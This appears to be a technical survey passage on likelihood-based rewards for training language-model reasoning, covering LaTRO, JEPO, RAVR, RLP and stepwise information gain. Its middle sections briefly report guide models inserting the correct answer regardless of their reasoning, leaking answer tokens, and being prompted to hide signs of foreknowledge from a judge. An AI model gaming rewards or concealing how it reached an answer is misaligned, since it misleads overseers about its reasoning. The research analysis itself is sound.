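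TRICE treats an answer as either right or wrong given the trace, so it needs an exact check and has no graded likelihood reward. Phan and colleagues used the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained only a "soft prompt", a set of input vectors placed before the text. On 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, TRICE averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 70.4% for training on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K it scored 74.7%, compared with 58.6% for training on human-written reasoning. Rejection sampling, which samples several traces and trains on the correct ones, scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K (77.9%) but lower on BIG-Bench Hard (64.6%).

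Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, introduce LaTRO, which does not check whether a trace leads to the correct answer. It samples 16 traces per question from the policy and rewards each with the log-probability of the reference answer, minus a penalty for traces that the original model would be unlikely to write. The penalty follows from the ELBO if the original model is the prior over traces and the current policy is $q$. The loss also includes a supervised term that trains the policy to write the reference answer after every sampled trace, and LaTRO penalizes traces longer than 500 tokens.

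They compared LaTRO with fine-tuning on GSM8K's written solutions, using one answer per question at the models' most probable tokens.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, LaTRO gained only about one point on average over the untrained models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models could already answer these questions well. They picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both training methods, which inflates both scores. The results show that the reward can teach a model more than written solutions do, but the baselines don't include reinforcement learning with a verifier, so it's unclear how the reward compares with checking answers.

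### JEPO against a checker

Tang and colleagues made that comparison with JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization). It samples four traces per question from the policy. In the single-sample version, each trace's reward is the log-probability of the reference answer after it. In the multi-sample version, a trace's advantage is the amount by which its presence raises the log of the group's mean likelihood:

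$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)$$

The loss adds a supervised term with an adjustable weight, a penalty of 10 for badly formatted outputs, and a very small KL penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model.

The choice of bound visibly affects the advantages. For example, four traces might have reference likelihoods of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 before any rescaling.

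| Method | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | 0.233 | −0.007 | −0.100 | −0.127 |
| JEPO, single-sample | 1.67 | 0.45 | −0.72 | −1.40 |
| JEPO, multi-sample | 0.63 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

The single-sample version of JEPO punishes the worst trace almost as strongly as it rewards the best. The multi-sample version mainly rewards the best trace, as VeriFree does. Unlike VeriFree, both versions would give the same advantages if all four likelihoods were a hundred times smaller.

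Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, and compared JEPO with training that used a symbolic mathematics program to check answers. At 8 billion parameters, multi-sample JEPO scored about the same as the checker-trained model on held-out problems, but lower on the training problems. Single-sample JEPO did worse than multi-sample JEPO. At 70 billion parameters, the JEPO model scored about 70% on the test set, modestly higher than the checker-trained model, but it also moved further from the starting model.

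They then trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 problems from Numina, a more varied mathematics collection in which the program could not check at least 40% of the answers. Judged by the program, the model trained on the program's reward improved slightly faster. When a language model rechecked the answers the program had rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the uncheckable problems. A combined method, which used the program's reward when at least one sampled answer passed and JEPO's loss when none did, did well on both measures.

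### The seven apples objection

LaTRO and single-sample JEPO have almost the same gradient. Leaving out baselines and penalties, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

In LaTRO and JEPO, the reward is the log-likelihood, and the supervised term has a fixed weight of 1, whereas VeriFree weights it by the reference likelihood. In the VeriFree paper, Zhou and colleagues criticize this fixed weight with their apples example, in which LaTRO and JEPO would still train the policy to answer "6" after a trace that arrives at 7. They suggest this could encourage poor reasoning.

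With a fixed weight on the answer's gradient, training pushes hardest on the answer where it fits the trace least. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the answer's own score (the number the model converts into a probability) is $1 - p$. With a fixed weight of 1, that is 0.99 after a flawed trace with $p = 0.01$ and 0.10 after a sound one with $p = 0.9$. VeriFree weights the gradient by $p$, which changes these figures to 0.0099 and 0.09. If the policy learned to write the reference answer after any trace, all traces would earn similar rewards and the reward would no longer favour good reasoning.

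But the objection does not apply equally to multi-sample JEPO. Differentiating the log of the group's mean likelihood gives each trace a weight equal to its share of the total. The next table shows the supervised weight in a group of two traces, before JEPO's adjustable multiplier.

| Method | Sound trace (0.9) | Flawed trace (0.01) beside it | Each trace when both are flawed (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
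| LaTRO and single-sample JEPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multi-sample JEPO | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| VeriFree | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The policy learns little from the flawed trace if the group also contains a sound one. But it learns more from flawed reasoning when every trace is wrong, which happens most on hard questions, where the logarithm was supposed to help.

Zhou and colleagues offer the objection as a hypothesis. The best test of it is from Tang and colleagues, who varied the weight on the supervised term. On MATH, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. Their explanation, which is close to the apples example, is that a larger weight teaches the policy to memorize the answer even when the trace is poor. On Numina, however, a weight near 1 worked better. They speculate that the trace for a long answer is often only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the answer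 from it. The objection therefore looks right for short answers, but JEPO's recipe already gives the supervised term almost no weight in that case.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) offer a rougher test in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the same non-mathematical questions with several methods and identical settings. Across nine benchmarks, VeriFree averaged 47.1, single-sample JEPO 46.5 and LaTRO 44.7, compared with 37.8 before training. Much of LaTRO's deficit comes from one mathematics benchmark, on which it scored below the base model. Without that benchmark, VeriFree averages 45.1, JEPO 44.4 and LaTRO 44.0. The methods also differ in their rewards, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the supervised weight, but they make a large effect unlikely.

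### Sampling traces with the answer in view

All these methods except TRICE sample traces from the question alone during training. If the policy almost never produces a useful trace, there is little to reward. Several later methods approximate the posterior by showing the model the answer while it generates the trace.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, prove that this helps in the ideal case. Let $s$ be the reference likelihood after a trace, with mean $\mu$ over the policy's own traces. Averaged over the exact posterior, the likelihood becomes

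$$\mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

In the two-trace example, it rises from 0.455 to 0.89. The proof concerns the exact posterior, though, and a model with the answer in its prompt may not sample from it. In a small experiment, Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed eight times each, gave the model the answers and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged more than half of the traces coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer.

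RAVR rewards each answer-guided trace by how far its log-probability reward, averaged per token, exceeds the average for traces written from the question alone, with negative values set to zero. A KL term pushes the two kinds of trace to be more alike, and its weight grows with the reward, so the policy learns mostly from guided traces that score above the unguided average. RAVR also trains on unguided traces. On GPQA-Diamond, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with RAVR scored 40.9%, compared with 35.4% for the best of the baselines that reward only correct answers, a difference of about eleven of the test's 198 questions.

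In their variational paper, Zhou and colleagues train a separate model to write traces from the question and an answer hint. It writes eight traces per question, and the policy learns from them by weighted fine-tuning. A trace's weight is high if it leads to the right answer and the policy could plausibly have written it without the hint. The best version judges correctness with a verifier, while another uses the reference answer's token probabilities. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, these versions averaged 55.7 and 55.2 on mathematics tests. Fine-tuning on the original data alone gave 51.4, and removing the hint lowered the verifier version's average to 48.2. These runs started from about 17,000 long traces written by stronger models, so they show that the hint helps but not that the method can teach reasoning from answers alone.

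Wen and colleagues' method, CoVRL, trains one model with two prompts. One has the model reason and then answer, and the other shows it the answer before it writes the reasoning. CoVRL picks one of the two at random for each training sample. The reward is the reference answer's log-probability minus the batch average. The loss adds a KL term, which keeps the mixture of the two prompts' outputs close to what the model writes from the question alone, and a supervised term, which covers only well-formatted samples with above-average rewards. That restriction is another way to avoid learning from the apples trace. In their nine-test comparison, CoVRL averaged 50.2, ahead of RLPR at 47.9 and RAVR at 47.8. It also improved three other Qwen base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters by 5.4 to 14.0 points.

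### Traces written backwards from the answer

A model that knows the answer can raise the reward without reasoning towards that answer. Phan and colleagues saw this when they tried a trained guide model before settling on TRICE. The guide imitated ordinary reasoning almost to the end, then inserted the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning. The KL divergence between the guide and the unguided model was about 0.61 nats up to the final-answer section and 42.5 nats within it, which means that the guide made the text of that section about $10^{18}$ times as probable as the unguided model did, on a geometric average.

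The KL term should discourage such jumps, since the unguided policy would almost never write them. But Zhou and colleagues found in their variational work that a guide trained on the ELBO could still take shortcuts, such as leaking answer tokens into the trace. They reversed the direction of the KL divergence, which amounts to training the guide on traces that the policy wrote without a hint and that led to correct answers.

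Foreknowledge is harder to detect when a guided trace uses exactly the right substitution at the first attempt and gives a plausible reason for it, although the model chose it by knowing the result. RAVR prompts the model for this kind of text, a first-person account that reads as a real-time discovery and never hints at the reference answer. The model is therefore told to hide the very signs a judge would look for. A policy trained on such choices may be unable to make them when the answer is missing, even though a valid derivation remains valid however it was found and people learn from worked solutions too.

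Throughout Wen and colleagues' training, guided traces, which the model wrote with the answer in view, scored higher than unguided ones. They take this as evidence that the answer guides the model to better reasoning, but a trace that leaks the answer or adopts its wording would also score higher. The rewards of unguided traces rose as well, which is better evidence that the model learned something useful from the guided ones. Their test of the mixing ratio is also better evidence. Using guided traces 90% of the time gave better results than using them 10% of the time, but an even split beat both. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker results at 90% to the mismatch between training with the answer and being tested without it.

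## The case for rewarding thoughts that predict ordinary text

The methods so far need questions with stored answers. Ordinary text could remove that requirement, because a training program can cut a document at any point and use the text before the cut as the question and the next token as the reference answer. The model writes a thought at the cut, and the program rewards the thought if it makes the actual next token more probable.

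The hope is that text is hard to predict partly because its author left some reasoning out. A proof, for example, skips steps, and a reader who fills them in can better guess the next line. The model also writes its thought without seeing the next token, so it can't work backwards from the answer, as a model can when it writes the guided traces in RAVR and CoVRL.

### Quiet-STaR

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended STaR from question banks to web text. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write a short thought after every token of a passage. Writing the thoughts one position at a time would be far too slow, so the method generates them for all positions in parallel and hides each thought from the others. The unfamiliar thoughts make predictions worse at first, so a small extra network learns how to blend the prediction made after each thought with the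 prediction made without it.

A thought's reward is the log-probability of the next several tokens under the blended prediction, minus the average of this value for all thoughts at the same position. Scoring several tokens instead of one makes the reward depend less on the exact next word. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

After training on mathematical web pages, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. The model had not trained on either test and answered without writing out a solution. When it wrote eight solutions to each question and the most common answer counted, its score on 128 GSM8K questions rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA, and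 in several runs the scores eventually fell as training continued.

The thoughts made almost no difference on the average token. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, no amount of thinking helps much in predicting "ing" after "the person is run". The improvement came mostly on hard tokens, especially where recalling something helps, such as the name of a theorem. They also note that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from thoughts. The reward therefore measures only what an imperfect model gains from the extra computation.

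Generating these thoughts takes a lot of computation because the model writes many hidden tokens for each visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in progressively harder stages until it can predict text without writing thoughts.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) replaced the graded reward with a right-or-wrong one. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model reasons at length and then guesses how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. This is RLVR with an exact-match verifier. For one-token guesses, the expected reward over the model's possible guesses equals the probability reward, as in VeriFree.

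Most tokens are easy to predict, so RPT first uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the positions where the next token is uncertain, and trains only on those. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, which are far from ordinary text.

On the easiest of three sets of uncertain tokens, the starting model predicted 41.6% correctly without reasoning but only 3.3% when it reasoned first, probably because it had learned to solve problems rather than guess the next word. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that gain came from teaching the model to predict text after reasoning, which it could barely do before. Compared with the starting model's direct predictions, the gain was 3.5 points on this set and 3.3 points on the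 hardest.

RPT also raised the model's score from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1 to 39.0 on SuperGPQA. On 200 reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same text cut it to 10.7%. The drop is so large that the ordinary training probably stopped the model from reasoning at length, which makes that training a weak baseline for RPT.

### How RLP computes its reward

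Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, returned to graded rewards and applied them to base models. One round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks one token at random in each document and gives the model the text before it, $x_{<t}$.
2. The model writes 16 thoughts about what comes next, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. The model scores the true next token, $x_t$, after each thought.
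4. A slowly updated copy of the model scores the same token with no thought.
5. The program subtracts the copy's score to get each thought's reward, then makes thoughts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

For a thought $z_t$, the reward is

$$r(z_t) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_t) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the copy's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this information gain. It is a likelihood gain in the sense used so far. Only the thought tokens receive a gradient. RLP has no supervised term that trains the model to write $x_t$ after a bad thought, so the seven apples objection does not apply.

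The reward has a close link to cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary pretraining minimizes. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to tokens drawn from real text. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token, then for any fixed thought

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p^*}\left[r(z_t)\right] = \mathrm{CE}\left(p^*, \bar{p}_\phi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right) - \mathrm{CE}\left(p^*, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, z_t)\right)$$

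Suppose "we can go over some" continues with "steps" in 70% of texts and with "examples" in 30%. The copy gives these words probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and the model gives them 0.60 and 0.15 after a thought. The reward is 0.41 nats when the next word is "steps" and −0.29 when it is "examples", which averages to 0.20. Cross-entropy falls by the same amount, from 1.12 to 0.93. A thought that makes the model overconfident in one continuation therefore loses reward whenever the text continues differently.

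The expected reward is also a lower bound, by the same use of Jensen's inequality as in LaTRO and single-sample JEPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[r(z_t)\right] \leq \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_t)\right]}{\bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

The right-hand side is the improvement from averaging the model's predictions over all its thoughts. The two sides are equal only when every thought leads to the same probability for $x_t$, as happens when the model ignores its thoughts.

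A positive reward doesn't prove that the thought helped. The two scores come from different weights as well as different inputs, so part of the difference may reflect what the model has learned since the copy's weights were current. Yang and colleagues make a related point about RLPR, that subtracting a no-reasoning score does not establish that the trace caused the gain.

### The lagged copy

After each update, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model:

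$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons for this compromise. The model would drift too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be fair, and the copy's low scores would make rewards easy to earn. A copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

However, the copy's score has no effect on training in the method's published equations. Like VeriFree, RLP subtracts the average reward of the other thoughts at the same position from each thought's reward, so the copy's score cancels, as any no-reasoning baseline would. In the paper's example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30 and advantages of −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. If the copy's log-probability were 1 lower, all four rewards would be positive, but the advantages would stay the same.

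Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried decay rates of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the averages were 38.8, 39.2, 39.5 and 39.2 respectively. Unless the code differs from the equations, these differences are chance variation between runs. The copy is still useful for measuring whether thoughts improve on the ordinary prediction. But the gradient is a policy gradient on the log-probability reward with a group baseline, which is single-sample JEPO without its supervised term.

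### Results before and after post-training

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a billion tokens of general pretraining text. A comparison model continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. All models then went through identical post-training, first supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR.

| Test | Base model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
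| MATH-500 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| MMLU | 50.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.2 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| Overall average | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Overall average after post-training | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |

The overall averages contain an arithmetic error, because they divide the sum of five mathematics scores by six. They also count the science tests twice, once with the model's most probable answers and once with sampled ones. Dividing by five changes the first three averages to 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

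RLP's lead over continued pretraining comes mainly from the science and general-knowledge group, where continued pretraining made the model worse. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 8 points. In mathematics, the corrected averages are 29.2 for the base model, 36.9 after continued pretraining and 38.1 after RLP, so ordinary pretraining on the same text achieved most of the improvement.

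RLP's lead over continued pretraining halves after identical post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound with post-training. A 2.6-point lead is still a useful result.

The improvement was much larger on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model that mixes Transformer and Mamba layers. RLP started from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and used another 250 million, while the comparison model continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion. RLP's overall average was 61.3, compared with 42.8 for the comparison model, but RLP scored lower on AMC23, a set of competition problems, with 57.2 against 70.6. After post-training, RLP led on AMC23 by 75.0 to 62.2, but its overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, and it trailed by 64.8 to 66.9 on the science tests with sampled answers.

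Post-training mostly closes the gap, so the gap may have been a matter of format. The comparison model solved 80% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 72% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which suggests that it lost marks for reasons other than its mathematics. The evidence is clearer for an earlier checkpoint of the same model, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 11.6% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. RLP raised its GSM8K score from 29.6% to 81.4%, but its MMLU score only to 13.1%. RLP used a billion tokens, with a reward for one token per document, so it probably taught the model to use what it already knew rather than that much new arithmetic.

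Larger and stronger models also improved. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 60.7 to 65.0 after RLP on a billion tokens.

### Controls for compute and text

Writing 16 long thoughts per document takes far more computation than reading the document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore gave continued pretraining about 35 times as much text as RLP. They also tested RLP on several kinds of text, always with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The averages below leave out one competition test, so the base model's score is higher than in the previous table.

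| Training | Text | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 34.2 |
| Continued pretraining | CrossThink | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Continued pretraining | CrossThink | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | CrossThink | 170 million | 43.4 |
| RLP | Web pages | 170 million | 42.1 |
| RLP | Academic papers | 170 million | 41.7 |
| RLP | Mathematics textbooks | 170 million | 41.6 |
| RLP | OmniMath | 170 million | 41.4 |

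CrossThink contains questions and answers with written reasoning, and OmniMath is the collection of competition problems that RPT used. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the web text as question-and-answer pairs from web pages, so it is less ordinary than it sounds.

RLP leads the compute-matched run of continued pretraining by more than 5 points. The matching treats generating a token and training on one as equal amounts of compute, although generating takes about a third of the arithmetic, so in that respect the comparison favours continued pretraining. But generation is slow in practice, and an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a supervised fine-tuning step.

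In other respects the baseline was weak. Continued pretraining used batches of 6 million tokens and a learning rate of at most 0.000001, which is normal for reinforcement learning but very low for pretraining. The run on 170 million tokens therefore made only about 28 small updates, compared with 200 for RLP. The run on 6 billion tokens made about 1,000, so it is the fairer comparison.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with their own runs of RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When both methods trained on OmniMath, RLP averaged 43.4 and RPT 41.7, although RPT rewarded more tokens per document. When they trained on CrossThink with the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7. The model learns nothing from RPT's right-or-wrong reward when its guesses at a token are all wrong or all right, which may explain much of the gap. The original RPT experiments started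 from a far stronger model.

### Reasoning or likely phrasing

The reward depends only on how much a thought raises the log-probability of the text that follows, measured in nats. A thought that carries out a calculation and raises the probability of the correct digit from 0.3 to 0.9 gains 1.10 nats, the same as a thought that guesses the author's next word is "steps" and raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6.

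Many published examples are of the second kind. One thought from RPT lists "common phrases" that might follow "we can go over some", including "steps" and "examples". An RLP thought about a news story on a school ornament competition predicts that the next sentence will add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and includes a plan to keep the neutral tone. In Quiet-STaR, a thought containing "to be the more difficult" came just before the words "trickiest for students". Zelikman and colleagues observe that such near-continuations are sometimes the most useful thoughts. Other thoughts contain relevant knowledge, such as one stating that magnesium nitride forms from magnesium, which helped the model predict that the procedure begins by heating the metal.

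Thoughts about phrasing may help predict text, but it's less obvious why training on them would improve mathematics. One explanation is that predicting enough of the rewarded tokens requires real inference. Another is that RLP mostly teaches a base model to write a long, relevant passage before answering, which helps on almost any test.

Several of RLP's ablations fit the second explanation. Every text raised the average by at least 7 points, and the choice of text changed it by only 2. Training on only the science part of CrossThink raised the mathematics average to 49.2, slightly above the 48.2 from training on only the mathematics part. The billion-token run on mixed text averaged 40.9, no better than the runs on 170 million tokens. The length of the thoughts mattered most. With a limit of 64 tokens, the trained model scored 2.8% on GSM8K, compared with 54.2% for the base model. It scored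 46.6% with a limit of 512 and 77.1% with 2,048. A model that learns to think briefly apparently also thinks briefly on tests, which lowers its scores.

But the second explanation can't account for everything. RPT's models also practise writing thoughts, yet they barely improved on the base model in the CrossThink comparison, so the kind of reward must matter. CrossThink, whose text is rich in reasoning, also gave the best result of the six texts. A run that rewarded thoughts for predicting a token from an unrelated document would help distinguish the two explanations. If test scores rose nearly as much, the content of the predictions would matter little.

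### Longer targets and model judges

Later methods train the model to predict more than the next token. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model reason about the next segment of a text and then write it. A second model checks whether the result means the same as the real segment, so a correct continuation can earn the reward even if it is worded differently. However, this brings back a model verifier, which the policy may learn to exploit. The published version (2026) reports a gain of 4.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base in continued pretraining and 3.4% after post-training.

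Real text may also be a poor reference. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should often not reproduce the actual continuation, because it may be badly written, unsafe or false. A likelihood reward would favour thoughts that predict even a false continuation. They instead have a stronger model rewrite the next 128 tokens and judge the rewrite against the original and the policy's own attempts. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this method improved factual accuracy by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining. In a separate stage, they insert thoughts into pretraining text, train a model on the result, and then use reinforcement learning with a judge that compares the model's continuation with the real one.

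Another open question is where a model should think, since thinking before most tokens doesn't help enough to justify the compute. Quiet-STaR generates a thought at every token, RPT filters for uncertain tokens, and RLP chooses tokens at random. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proposes an objective under which a model could insert thoughts anywhere but would write long ones only for difficult passages. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts reinforcement pretraining to models that reason by running their internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing thoughts.

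Other researchers connect reinforcement learning with pretraining without rewarding the prediction of text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses rewards to change the probability of the model's output on its own, instead of its probability given the question. Making incorrect reasoning less probable in this way was especially effective. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tests how early in pretraining ordinary reinforcement learning becomes useful, with the pretraining objective unchanged. On GSM8K, it already worked after about 4 billion tokens. So where a question bank exists, a model may be able to start learning to reason early without rewards for predicting text.

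## The case for measuring each step by its information gain

The rewards described so far give one score to a whole trace or thought, but a program can also score the reference answer after each step. It cuts the trace there, adds a short prompt such as "The answer is", and computes the likelihood of the reference answer. If the likelihood jumps after a step, that step probably made progress.

### Gains that add up

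Write $p_t$ for the reference likelihood after the first $t$ steps, so that $p_0$ is the no-reasoning baseline. The likelihood gain of step $t$ is

$$g_t = \log p_t - \log p_{t-1}$$

Suppose a shop cuts the price of a 100-dollar coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by another 20%, and the question asks for the final price. The reference answer is 64 dollars. A small model might give that answer these probabilities:

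| Step | Probability of "64" afterwards | Likelihood gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10 | |
| 1. The shop makes two cuts, one after the other. | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 2. The first cut takes off 20 dollars. | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| 3. That leaves 80, so the second cut takes off 16. | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| 4. 80 − 16 = 64. | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Whole trace | | 2.20 |

The gains add up to the gain of the whole trace (apart from rounding) because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

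$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = \log p_T - \log p_0$$

A model therefore can't increase the total by splitting the same trace into more steps. But the individual scores depend on where the program cuts the trace. If steps 2 and 3 were a single step, its gain would be 1.61 and the negative score would disappear.

Step 2 has the worst score, even though it is correct and step 3 builds on it. A model that has to answer right after reading "takes off 20 dollars" may subtract 20 twice and say 60. The likelihood gain measures how well the model would answer if it stopped after that step, which can differ from how well it would answer if it continued.

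Credit also depends on order when two steps are useful only together. Suppose the answer is the sum of two numbers and the trace works out each number in its own step. With only one of them, the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.10, as it did before the trace. With both, the probability is 0.80. The first step then gets a gain of 0 and the second gets 2.08, and if the trace had worked out the numbers in the opposite order, the credit would be reversed. For two facts $A$ and $B$ and an answer $Y$, information theory expresses this as

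$$I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B \mid A) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A \mid B)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The total gain is the same in either order, but each step's share depends on which comes first. Averaging over both orders would give each step 1.04, but most traces can't be reordered because later steps refer to earlier ones.

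### Becoming certain and becoming right

To compute entropy reduction, write $p_t(a)$ for the probability of answer $a$ after step $t$. The entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a) \log p_t(a)$$

and the entropy reduction of step $t$ is $H_{t-1} - H_t$.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A misleading step lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.1 and raises the wrong answer's to 0.9. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so the step appears to make progress, but the correct answer's log-probability falls by 1.61. A good step that raised the correct answer's probability to 0.9 would reduce entropy by the same amount.

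Entropy reduction needs no reference answer, so a program can compute it while a model works on a question nobody has solved. However, it is easy to confuse with progress towards the truth. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines progress as how much closer a step brings the model to the correct answer, but measures it by the fall in the entropy of the answer distribution, which it later uses as a training reward.

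Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, tested when the two measures agree. For entropy to be a useful guide, the steps that reduce it must also make the correct answer more probable on average. Checking this at every step would have cost too much, so they computed a correlation along each trace between the entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become more certain and more correct together. They tested 16 open models of 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, including these:

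| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC (school science) | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
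| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) | Fine-tuned and RL | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

In the Llama and Gemma base models, the correct answer often became less probable as certainty increased. Instruction tuning reversed this, while Qwen's base model already showed a strong positive correlation between certainty and the correct answer's probability on the easier tests. Entropy reduction is therefore a risky substitute for likelihood gain when a model has not been instruction-tuned or the problems are too hard for it.

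The −0.77 for the DeepSeek model may be partly an artifact. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same models and tests, stopped generation at 600 tokens and counted a missing answer as a distinct answer. If the earlier study used the same limit, a model that reasons at length would often have reached it on MATH before answering. The measured entropy would then have fallen as the model became more certain to give no answer. The follow-up also compared traces from different models on the same question and found that even traces with similar entropy at every stage could favour different answers.

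### Information a particular model can use

In ordinary information theory, none of the steps about the coat adds any information, because the question already determines the answer. The steps help only because a real model can do a limited amount of computation in one forward pass.

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, takes this limit into account. As *RORA* (2024) explains, it measures how much a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can learn about one thing from another. For a rationale $R$ (a written explanation), a question $X$ and an answer $Y$, the usable information is

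$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, R)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average negative log-probability that any predictor in the family can assign to the answer. Under this definition, computation can create information. A line of long multiplication may add a lot of information for a small model and none for a larger one that can multiply the numbers without writing out the steps. A step's likelihood gain therefore depends on both the step and the scorer.

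*REV* (2022) uses this idea to evaluate rationales. An older test checks whether a model predicts the label more accurately after reading the rationale, but a rationale that merely restates the label can pass it. REV instead estimates how much new information the rationale adds. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) uses a form of REV in which the score is the difference between two trained models' log-probabilities for the target text, one with the rationale and one without. It scored rationales for rewriting negative thoughts more positively, where the target is free text, and found positive average scores on all three of its datasets.

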